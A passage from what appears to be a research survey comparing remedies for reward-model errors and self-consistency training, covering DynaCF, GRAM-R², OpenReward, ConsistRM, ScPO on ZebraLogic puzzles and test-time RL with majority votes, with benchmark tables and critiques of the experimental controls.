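| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, maths | 67.3% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The training pairs are the same and the extra computation is only 12–13%, so more resources probably don't explain the gains. The test items are new, but the training already addresses the kind of difficulty they pose. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one, and DynaCF's edits remove just this sort of elaboration. On RewardBench 2, which doesn't vary style in this way, the larger model gained 0.1 points. The improvement in maths was also small.

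When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary model. The reward head is random before training, so the change in its score after an edit doesn't indicate which shortcuts it will learn. The result also shows that not every uneven weighting helps. A stricter control would shuffle the up-to-date weights among the pairs. Training on the edited answers as additional preference pairs, instead of using them only to measure sensitivity, lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to as low as 73.8%. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy, so DynaCF has so far been shown only to improve the ordering of answers.

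### Reasoning before judging

Generative judges can write out an argument before they choose. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) aimed to train this ability with few human explanations. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples with human feedback to explain why a given label was right. This model wrote reasons for a million labelled pairs, and a smaller judge learned to produce both the reasons and the labels. The judge then labelled 1.5 million more pairs in three rounds, with the larger model again writing the reasons. Majority votes and a confidence threshold were used to remove doubtful labels.

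With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, a scalar reward model trained on the million labelled pairs scored 76.0% on RM-Bench. A generative judge trained only on the labels of the same pairs scored 79.2%. Adding self-labelled pairs without reasons raised this to 80.4%, and the full method, GRAM-R², reached 85.7%. More than half of the total gain therefore came with the written reasons. But the reasons contained information from human explanations and a 14-billion-parameter model that the scalar model did not have, and GRAM-R² also had a final round of training on HelpSteer3. The fair control would be a scalar model that was also trained on the larger model's judgements.

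On JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, GRAM-R² scored 83.7%, compared with 69.4% for the label-only judge and 67.1% for the scalar model. On the maths pairs, GRAM-R² and the label-only judge both scored 87.5%. On the knowledge pairs, even the scalar model scored 88.2%, while o3-mini at its highest effort scored 67.5%. Such a large lead from ordinary training is a good reason to check whether the million training pairs overlap with the test questions.

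Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference outside these fixed pairs. They describe the label-only judge as brittle in best-of-N on several benchmarks, despite its good pairwise score, and attribute this to overfitting. GRAM-R² held up better as N grew. They also trained policies with PPO and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose from 3.1% before PPO to 7.4% with the scalar model as the reward, 10.2% with the label-only judge and 13.8% with GRAM-R². In this case, the policies ranked in the same order as their reward models did on RM-Bench.

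Reasoning doesn't help much if the judge lacks the relevant facts. The judge in *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical abstracts before it decides. Hu and colleagues made 27,000 training pairs without human labels by having a language model answer each question once with a source document and once without it. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one. When the judge's verdict is correct in training, it gets a reward, plus a bonus if it also chose a suitable tool. When the researchers gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, the judge learned to search far too much.

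The results on familiar and unfamiliar data are very different:

| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Training pairs | Familiar tests | PandaLM | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 91.3% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| RRM-7B | 420,000 | 54.3% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 54.2% | 72.7% | 68.3% |

OpenReward beat RRM-7B, a judge that reasons without tools, by 37 points on the familiar tests but by an average of only 0.4 points on the two unfamiliar ones. The familiar test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs, from the same kinds of documents that OpenReward's tools search. A judge can often do well on them by finding the document that one of the answers was based on.

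Hu and colleagues did include a control on the familiar tests, training RM-R1 further on the same 27,000 pairs without tools. Its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0%. The remaining 23 points came from the tools and the training built around them. The unfamiliar tests need the same control. On the other hand, the comparison on RewardBench may be unfair to OpenReward, because the training data of several rivals, including RM-R1, overlap substantially with that benchmark.

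To test how each judge affects a trained policy, Hu and colleagues used it to choose preference pairs for DPO. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0% with OpenReward's pairs and to 47.1% with RM-R1's. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the policy trained with OpenReward's pairs scored 50.1%, no better than before training, while the policy trained with RM-R1's scored 51.5%.

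### Training a judge on its own agreement

A judge's verdicts can also be put to a vote. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, sample eight verdicts on each pair during training and use their agreement in place of a gold label. Each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. The label is then

label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of past labels for this pair)

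If the current verdicts average −0.2 but the past labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the second answer is labeled better. A sum of zero gives no reward. Otherwise, verdicts that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get −1. A matching verdict gets another 0.1 if its written critique is among those most similar to the rest.

The table shows average scores over five benchmarks. All the trained judges learned from HelpSteer3 by reinforcement learning:

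| Source of the reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Gold labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Current votes | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Current votes and past labels | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| The same, plus the critique reward (ConsistRM) | 71.0% | 73.5% |

ConsistRM beat training on gold labels by about a point, but only ConsistRM had the critique reward. Without it, votes and past labels did slightly better than gold labels for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one. The experiments did not include a judge trained on gold labels plus the critique reward, so they don't show that votes are better than gold labels.

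Some of the gain also comes from judging more consistently when the answers are swapped, rather than from being better at telling which answer is better. On RewardBench, the smaller ConsistRM judge scored 80.3%, and the one trained on gold labels scored 80.0%. When a judge had to be right in both orders of the answers, the scores were 74.2% and 71.4%. JudgeBench, where ConsistRM had its largest lead for this model, also uses the stricter rule.

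To test distribution shift, Liang and colleagues trained judges on the general pairs in HelpSteer3 and tested them on CodePrefBench, a set of preferences about code. ConsistRM scored 66.6% with the smaller model and 72.1% with the larger, compared with 62.1% and 69.7% for judges trained on gold labels. These gains are larger than those on the five general benchmarks, but the same critique reward could explain them. The experiment did not include a policy.

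Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used gold labels to choose the training data, removing every pair on which all eight of the model's initial verdicts were correct. A developer without gold labels could not apply this filter. They could drop all unanimous pairs instead, but that would also remove the pairs on which all eight verdicts were wrong.

The share of correct labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps, so many majorities that began wrong must have become right. In theory, training on majorities should entrench the wrong ones, but that theory doesn't account for learning from other pairs, which is probably how the judge improved. Without the past labels, the larger judge averaged 70.4%, slightly worse than with no training.

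### More than one cause

Errors specific to one training run must contribute to the problem, because an ensemble of ordinary reward models helped more than it should have if the loss of pretrained features were the only cause. When the training set shrank from 400,000 pairs to 40,000, GRM's advantage on HHH-Alignment grew from 6.4 points to 8.4, while the ensemble's fell from 3.4 to 1.9.

Shortcuts are a real cause, but the DynaCF results suggest that giving less weight to the pairs from which a reward model learns them does more than reduce its reliance on style. It also seems to have made the model better at judging content. A model that only relied less on style would do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and worse on the easy ones, where style points to the right answer. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed the same. It rose on the normal comparisons, where both answers have the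 same style and a preference for elaborate formatting cannot decide the order.

Logical reasoning seems to be a separate problem. Written reasons raised accuracy on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs by 14 points over a judge trained only on labels, whereas DynaCF added only one or two points in maths and GRM's results in maths were erratic. A reward model that can't solve a puzzle can't judge the answers by their content, even after its shortcuts are removed.

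Two of these experiments allow a rough comparison between scalar reward models and judges, because both used Qwen3-8B and HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench, the scalar model with DynaCF scored 74.2%, the untrained judge 75.8% and the judge trained with ConsistRM 78.3%. On RewardBench, the scalar model moved from last to first with 87.5%, compared with 81.6% for the untrained judge and 85.6% for ConsistRM. The scoring rules for scalar models and judges may differ, but that would not easily explain the change in ranking, so which remedy looks best depends on the errors that the test contains.

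Better labels seem to be the least promising remedy, at least for judges of this size. Replacing votes with gold labels changed ConsistRM's average by half a point or less, and most of the shortfall Le and colleagues measured on new datasets remained even with perfect labels. To separate the other causes, researchers would have to combine the remedies on one base model and one dataset. If GRM and DynaCF correct the same fault, using both should help little more than using either alone.

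## Self-consistency against a reward model on logic puzzles

Prasad and colleagues compared self-consistency with a reward model, ArmoRM, by using each to choose preference pairs and then training policies on those pairs. Their method, Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), chooses pairs using the policy's own votes. On ZebraLogic, whose logic puzzles were new to ArmoRM, the votes ordered more pairs correctly than ArmoRM did, and training on them produced a better policy. Prasad and colleagues attribute ArmoRM's weak result to the unfamiliar puzzles, but other results in their paper make this explanation less certain.

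### A three-house puzzle

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, illustrate the format with three houses in a row, where Arnold, Eric and Peter live. One of them drinks milk, one tea and one water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues, in shortened form, are:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
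5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so the milk drinker, who is Eric, lives in house 3 and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1, and house 3 is taken, so Arnold lives in house 2 and drinks water. Peter lives in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer is not in house 1 and the cook is in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

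| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | Tea | Gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | Water | Cooking |
| 3 | Eric | Milk | Photography |

ZebraLogic has 1,000 such puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. A program makes each puzzle by filling a grid at random, listing true clues about it, and removing clues as long as a solver still finds only one solution. There are (N!)^M ways to fill a grid with N houses and M attributes, which is 216 for the example and about 10^17 for the largest puzzles.

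Puzzle accuracy is the share of grids that are completely right, and cell accuracy is the share of individual cells that are right. A model that swaps the tea and the water in the example gets seven of nine cells right but fails the puzzle. Bruun and Smart (2025) point out in *MultiZebraLogic* that cell accuracy can be too harsh. If a model moves every occupant one house along, and the last one to the front, each person still has the right drink and hobby but no cell is right. They found that this rarely happens. Filling in the grids at random would get about 25% of ZebraLogic's cells right but only about 2% of its puzzles.

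### Scores then and now

In early 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark and GPT-4o solved 31.7%. GPT-4o solved 80.0% of the small puzzles and 2.5% of the large ones. Newer models have nearly solved the benchmark. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 94.2% for a version of Qwen3 that answers without extended reasoning, and the *ZebraLogic* page on LLM Stats, a results website, lists 97.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking.

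Small models have improved too. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, measured 66.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A 24-billion-parameter model reached 97.9% by translating the clues into input for a logic solver. They also made a harder set, ZebraExtreme, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. The best system with a solver got 84.75% of those puzzles right. No model they ran without a solver got more than 1.25%, with output limited to about 30,000 tokens.

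Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Instruct on the puzzles. Before training, it solved 11.6% of ZebraLogic. Their comparison therefore uses a policy that usually gets the puzzles wrong, which is a hard case for voting.

### From votes to training pairs

A round of ScPO starts with problems that have no answers attached. The policy samples eight solutions to each maths problem or sixteen to each puzzle, and a program counts how many solutions agree on each answer. Two puzzle solutions agree only if every cell is the same.

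The next step is to drop problems on which the policy shows little agreement. For maths, the most common answer needs at least half the votes in the first round. For puzzles, Prasad and colleagues required only two votes out of sixteen in the first round and eight in the second. Even a three-house puzzle allows hundreds of different grids, so two samples with unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same one, though samples that share a faulty deduction can still match.

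From each remaining problem, the method takes a solution with the most votes as the chosen answer and one with the fewest as the rejected answer. The pair gets a weight:

w = (votes for chosen − votes for rejected) / number of samples

If the chosen grid has 6 votes out of 16 and the rejected grid has 1, the weight is 5/16 = 0.3125. A pair with 2 votes against 1 has a weight of 0.0625, so it counts a fifth as much. A tie has a weight of zero. If all the samples agree, there is no answer to reject, so for maths the researchers drew eight more samples at a higher temperature, which makes the sampling more random.

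The weight multiplies a loss with two parts:

loss = w × (DPO loss − α × log π(y_chosen | x) / length of y_chosen)

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference model. This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so training can lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The second part discourages this by raising the probability of the chosen answer. Prasad and colleagues set α to 1 and DPO's β to 0.5.

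ScPO also trains on problems that a language model writes. For maths, Llama-3 8B Instruct is given four example problems and writes a similar one. For puzzles, it changes the names and attributes in an existing puzzle, for example replacing drinks with foods, and keeps the logic as similar as it can. No one has to solve the new problems. If one is unanswerable, the samples will probably disagree and the vote threshold will remove it.

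### What ArmoRM had learned from

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed ArmoRM to predict ratings on 19 scales, including correctness, safety and verbosity. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and decides how much each scale counts:

score = Σ g_i × (r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity)

Here r_i is the predicted rating on scale i, and g_i is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The developers chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating no longer rises with verbosity on a reference dataset. The gate can give most of the weight to correctness on a maths problem and to safety on a dangerous request.

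Prasad and colleagues count GSM8K and MATH as familiar to ArmoRM and ZebraLogic as unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues' list of training data fits this for MATH and ZebraLogic, because it includes 80,000 pairs from a dataset of MATH solutions that people had marked step by step, but no collection of logic-grid puzzles. The list doesn't name GSM8K, though those problems may have come in through a more general dataset or through the earlier reward model that supplied ArmoRM's language-model layers.

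At this stage, Wang and colleagues used the MATH pairs to train only the gate, with everything else frozen. The gate takes only the prompt as input, so ArmoRM could learn from the pairs which scales matter for a maths problem, but not how to recognise a wrong step. Any such ability had to come from the earlier reward model or from the ratings data.

ArmoRM and the policy are also both built on Llama-3 8B. The policy fails most of the puzzles even though it can write out its reasoning. ArmoRM has to score a finished grid without writing anything, although a typical puzzle has about ten clues to check. It scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but those didn't require this kind of checking.

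### Correct orderings, reversals and ties

Prasad and colleagues checked the orderings from ArmoRM and self-consistency votes against gold labels. ArmoRM reversed more pairs on all three datasets, while votes produced more ties. On ZebraLogic, votes gave 12.3% more correct orderings.

For ZebraLogic, then, the treatment of ties makes no difference to which signal wins, because votes had both more correct orderings and fewer reversals. The results for the other two datasets are harder to read. A signal with fewer reversals and more ties can have either more or fewer correct orderings than its rival, as these invented counts for 100 pairs show:

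| Signal | Correct | Reversed | Tied | Ties count as misses | Ties earn half a point | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 62.5% | 63% |
| B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 72.5% | 85% |

Signal A orders more pairs correctly in total, but B is right much more often when it gives an order. A developer who trains on A's orderings gets 95 pairs, more than a third of them in the wrong order, while B's orderings provide 65 pairs, with about 15% in the wrong order.

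Whether B's pairs are better for training depends on how much a reversed pair hurts compared with a missing one. Prasad and colleagues have some evidence on this from MATH, where they varied the vote threshold and trained a policy for one round each time. The margin in this table is the accuracy of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected answers, in percentage points:

| Votes required | Training pairs | Margin | Accuracy after training |
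|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 | 14.8% |

Pairs with two right answers or two wrong ones cancel out of the margin, so it equals the share of correct orderings minus the share of reversals. Multiplied by the number of pairs, it gives the surplus of correct orderings over reversed ones, which is about 1,200, 1,060, 1,030 and 480 in the four rows. The best policy came from the third row, even though the first had a larger surplus. Up to a point, a smaller and cleaner set of pairs was worth more. (A higher threshold also removes harder problems, so the rows differ in more than the quality of their labels.)

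Prasad and colleagues also used Somers' D, a rank correlation, to measure how closely votes track correctness. It is 1 if answers with more votes are always more accurate, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is always wrong. They calculated it from the most and least common answers to each test problem. With eight samples per problem, it was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. With only two, it was 0.39 on GSM8K and 0.66 on ZebraLogic.

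Votes are most informative on the dataset where the policy is least accurate, probably in part because two samples seldom produce the same whole grid by accident. But Somers' D is calculated over a whole test set, so it also compares answers to different puzzles. On a two-house puzzle most samples may agree on the right grid, while on a six-house puzzle sixteen samples may give sixteen different wrong grids. This difference raises Somers' D even if votes can't separate a right grid from a wrong one within either puzzle. A high Somers' D is therefore good evidence for dropping problems with little agreement and weighting the rest, but weaker evidence that votes can order two answers to the same puzzle. Prasad and colleagues report it only for votes, so it doesn't show how votes compare with ArmoRM.

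### The trained policies

For the reward-model comparison, Prasad and colleagues paired the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest, and trained with the same two-part loss but a weight of 1 for every pair. They also tested an older method, LMSI, which fine-tunes the policy on solutions that reach the majority answer and uses no rejected answers. These are the results on ZebraLogic:

| Policy | All puzzles | Easy | Hard | Cells |
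|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct, before training | 11.6% | 40.0% | 0.4% | 39.1% |
| ArmoRM's pairs, one round | 11.3% | 37.9% | 1.0% | 42.1% |
| LMSI, one round | 16.2% | 51.1% | 2.6% | 45.8% |
| LMSI, two rounds | 16.8% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 46.9% |
| ScPO, one round | 17.0% | 54.3% | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| ScPO, two rounds | 18.1% | 58.2% | 2.5% | 45.2% |

Each of the 1,000 puzzles counts for 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The policy trained on ArmoRM's pairs solved 113 puzzles, three fewer than before training, although it filled in more cells correctly. After two rounds of ScPO, the policy solved 181 puzzles, 65 more than before training, and about 50 of the additional puzzles were easy. Accuracy on hard puzzles stayed at 2.5%. The second round raised puzzle accuracy but lowered cell accuracy.

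ScPO's final score was also slightly above the 17.2% of the much larger Llama-3 70B. But the difference was only nine puzzles, and the larger model had not been trained on these puzzles or others like them.

On maths, ScPO came close to training on gold labels. After two rounds from the base version of Llama-3 8B, it reached 63.9% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% with training on pairs built from the known answers. On MATH the figures were 19.7% and 20.3%. Combining gold pairs, weighted at 1, with voted pairs on new problems raised GSM8K accuracy to 66.6% but made almost no difference on MATH.

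### Does unfamiliarity explain the gap?

If ArmoRM's pairs were poor because logic puzzles were new to it, ArmoRM should have done much better on maths. The table compares the policies after one round, the only round for which Prasad and colleagues report a reward-model result on all three datasets. They repeated the maths experiments with Llama-3.1.

| Dataset and policy | Before | ArmoRM's pairs | ScPO | ScPO's lead in points |
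|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.0% | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1 8B | 43.1% | 58.6% | 61.6% | 3.0 |
| MATH, Llama-3 8B | 14.5% | 18.1% | 17.4% | −0.7 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1 8B | 15.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% | −1.3 |
| ZebraLogic, Llama-3 8B Instruct | 11.6% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 5.7 |

ScPO's largest lead over the reward model was on GSM8K, which is supposed to be familiar, and was more than twice its lead on ZebraLogic. On MATH, the reward model was slightly ahead, but ScPO overtook it in the second round with both policies. With the same reward model, ScPO's lead on GSM8K was 12.4 points with Llama-3 but only 3.0 with Llama-3.1, although ScPO also trained on about 5,700 generated problems with Llama-3.1 and none with Llama-3.

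Unfamiliarity explains the results better when they are compared by improvement. On GSM8K, ArmoRM's pairs gave the Llama-3 policy 38% of the improvement that ScPO gave it, and the Llama-3.1 policy 84%. On MATH they gave more improvement than ScPO, and on ZebraLogic they gave none. If GSM8K was missing from ArmoRM's training data, this order fits the theory, because ArmoRM did best on MATH, the one dataset that was certainly included. But ZebraLogic is the only clearly unfamiliar dataset, and it also differs from the others in the policy's starting point, the number of samples and the length of the final answer, any of which could affect the result.

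Difficulty is another possible explanation. On most of the hard puzzles, probably none of the sixteen sampled grids is right. The reward model then has to choose between wrong answers in every pair, however familiar it is with logic puzzles.

### Other differences between the two methods

ScPO drops such puzzles, while ArmoRM's pairs came from all 1,000. In the first round, ScPO kept about 400 of the original puzzles and added about 2,000 rewritten ones. The policies therefore differed in the number of pairs, the puzzles behind them and the weight of each pair, as well as in the signal that ordered the answers. A developer could filter and weight pairs by the gap between reward-model scores, but Prasad and colleagues didn't test this.

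The maths results control for some of these differences. In the first round on GSM8K with Llama-3, neither method used new problems, and both had similar numbers of pairs, about 5,300 for ScPO and 5,500 for ArmoRM. Removing ScPO's weights lowered its score from 61.0% to 58.5%, still 9.9 points ahead of the reward model. The weights and the amount of data therefore explain little of the gap on GSM8K, which leaves the vote threshold and the orderings themselves as possible explanations.

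The same exercise on MATH favours the reward model. With the lowest vote threshold, ScPO scored 15.4% using about 6,700 pairs, while the reward model scored 18.1% using about 6,400. The policy initially solved only about one MATH problem in seven, and the majority answer is unreliable when most samples are wrong, as the calculation with Condorcet's theorem showed. ScPO's competitive result on MATH therefore depended on discarding most of the problems.

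There is no experiment of this kind for ZebraLogic, but LMSI provides a partial check. It also filtered puzzles by votes, but it learned only from the majority answers. It had as many original and rewritten puzzles as ScPO in the first round and slightly fewer in the second, about 2,400 against 2,700. It reached 16.2% after one round and 16.8% after two, a total gain about four-fifths as large as ScPO's. Most of the benefit on puzzles therefore doesn't require preference pairs, so better pairwise ordering can't be the main reason for it. The remaining 1.3 points are only 13 puzzles, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. Preference pairs seem to have mattered more on GSM8K with Llama-3, where LMSI reached 56.7% after two rounds and ScPO reached 63.9%.

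Another problem is that ZebraLogic has only a test set, so the researchers trained the models on the test puzzles, without their solutions, for every method. This makes all the gains harder to interpret, though it doesn't obviously favour votes over the reward model. ScPO may have partly taught the policy to give, in a single attempt, the grid it would have reached by voting on the same puzzle. The rewritten puzzles add to this problem because they keep the logic of the originals under new names.

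In a third round of ScPO on maths, Prasad and colleagues found that using test questions instead of training questions raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4% on GSM8K and from 19.8% to 20.0% on MATH. These gains are small, but they come from a third round, and the first round on ZebraLogic could have benefited more.

### A second reward model

Prasad and colleagues tried only ArmoRM. Lin and colleagues compared voting with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which led the RewardBench ranking when they chose it. They sampled 32 solutions to each ZebraLogic puzzle, then selected one by vote and one by reward score. They did no training, so the threshold, the weights and the extra puzzles don't affect this comparison.

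| Method of selection | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 31.7% | 20.1% |
| Highest reward-model score | 33.9% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 38.0% | 24.5% |
| A right answer whenever there is one | 60.3% | 42.7% |

Voting did better than the reward model overall with both policies, but neither came close to finding all the right answers. The reward model did better on medium-sized puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, by 9.3% to 8.2%, a difference of about three puzzles. On small puzzles with GPT-4o, however, selecting by its score gave 77.8%, less than the 80.0% for a single answer.

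Lin and colleagues suggest that reward models designed mainly for chat may not generalize to logical reasoning. Their result supports the finding that votes are the better signal on these puzzles, and shows that the finding isn't specific to ArmoRM or Llama-3. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because they didn't run the same test on a kind of problem the reward model was trained on.

Their vote also differs in that it counts how often each cell's value occurs across the samples and scores each grid by the sum of those counts. If all 32 grids are different, an exact-match vote ties them all, but this one still scores a grid higher if it agrees with the others in most cells. ScPO could use such a vote to get pairs from puzzles that it now drops, at the risk of adding more wrong orderings.

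### What a cleaner comparison would hold fixed

Both signals should order the same sampled answers to the same puzzles. Each would then supply an equal number of pairs to train its own policy, taken where its vote margin or score gap is widest. Both policies would use the same loss and weighting rule. A third policy, trained on gold labels for those answers, would show how much a perfect ordering could achieve. Because a program generates ZebraLogic puzzles, the researchers could train on one set and test on another. They could also repeat each training run to measure how much scores vary by chance.

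Testing whether unfamiliarity is the cause would require two versions of the same reward model, one with logic puzzles in its training data and one with the same amount of other data. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the first version should do as well as self-consistency on puzzles, and the two versions should remain level on maths. If both versions still do worse than self-consistency on puzzles, it is more likely that a reward model of this size can't check a grid in one pass.

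The datasets should also be similar in difficulty, so the puzzles should be of sizes that the policy solves about as often as the maths problems. The original puzzles are too easy for the strongest current models, because nearly unanimous votes leave few pairs to order. Alternatives include using ZebraExtreme or adding irrelevant clues. Bruun and Smart found that adding five irrelevant clues to puzzles with four houses and five attributes lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points, give or take 7.

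## Training on majority votes instead of a reward model

ScPO uses votes to choose the preference pairs once per round. A developer can also use the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning and hold a new vote at every step. This removes the reward model, but it also removes any outside check, because the only evidence that an answer is right is that the policy often gives it.

### How the loop works

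Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied this idea to benchmark questions whose answers they withheld. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the same questions it will face in the test. Each step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. The program takes 32 of the 64 answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.
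4. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the updated policy casts the next vote.

The table shows the average accuracy of single answers before and after training on each benchmark:

| Policy | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 23.3% | 60.5% | 80.5% |
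| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9% | 46.7% | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% | 40.8% | 51.0% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain from 12.9% to 40.2% is about eight problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same policy's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The policy can become more accurate than its first votes, even though training moves it towards its own majority. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial 16-sample votes. If training on one question didn't affect the others, it would only strengthen whichever answer already led, so the policy must have learned something on some questions that changed its answers to others. Zuo and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B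 improved on the other benchmarks after training on one.

### Right rewards from a wrong majority

On AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems when training began. Zuo and colleagues attribute the success of training on such poor labels to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still gives many answers the correct reward. Suppose the policy samples 16 answers to a problem. Five share one wrong answer, two are right, and the other nine are scattered over different mistakes. The vote picks the wrong answer, so the five answers that match it wrongly get a reward of 1, and the two right answers wrongly get 0. The nine scattered errors get 0, as they would with the gold label, so nine of the 16 rewards are correct.

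When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, its most common answer received an average of 16.6% of the votes, so most errors were spread across many different answers and 92% of the rewards were correct. But the policy's accuracy was about 13%, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the policy nothing.

In the example with 16 answers, the average reward is 5/16 with the vote and 2/16 with gold labels. After GRPO subtracts the average, each of the five popular wrong answers gets +0.69 with the vote instead of −0.13 with gold labels, and each of the two right answers gets −0.31 instead of +0.88. The correlation between the two sets of rewards is −0.25. It is negative whenever the majority is wrong and some other answer is right, because no answer then gets a 1 from both. Lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong majority, but they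 can't explain why the policy improves.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, take the opposite view, that lucky hits limit what training can achieve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority votes as labels and once with gold labels. With votes, the majority's share of the answers rose much faster, but accuracy levelled off once that share was near its maximum. The final scores were 22.1% with votes and 62.7% with gold labels. Both runs trained on the 30 test problems, so much of the gap may come from the gold-trained policy memorising their answers. On MATH-500, which has far more problems to memorise, the scores were 80.4% with votes and 90.8% with gold labels.

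### Comparing the updates themselves

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers a better explanation of why wrong majorities do so little harm. It compares the updates that different rewards would produce on the same answers. An update changes all of a policy's billions of parameters at once, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

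For each sampled answer, the researchers stored the direction in parameter space that would make the answer more probable, compressed to 65,536 numbers. The update under any reward is a weighted sum of these directions, and only the weights depend on the reward. The comparison therefore uses the same prompts and samples for every reward.

Two updates from gold labels don't point the same way either if they come from different prompts, because most of what a prompt contributes is specific to it. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into two halves and corrected for this noise:

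corrected cosine = (votes against gold) / √(gold against gold × votes against votes)

Each comparison takes one update from each half. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three cosines are 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which give 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997. The results for all five policies, before any training, were:

| Policy | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
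| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.97–1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.92–1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.94–1.07 |

The estimate can exceed 1 by chance, though a true cosine cannot. As far as the data can show, training on votes moves each policy, on average, in the same direction as training on gold labels would. The estimates are much more precise for Qwen3-1.7B-Base than for the Llama models.

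Training on majority votes can still help on a prompt whose majority answer is wrong, because the other prompts in the batch have far more effect on the policy's output for that prompt. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on it. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts with both right and wrong answers had a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the full vote-based update would still have increased the chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

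### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

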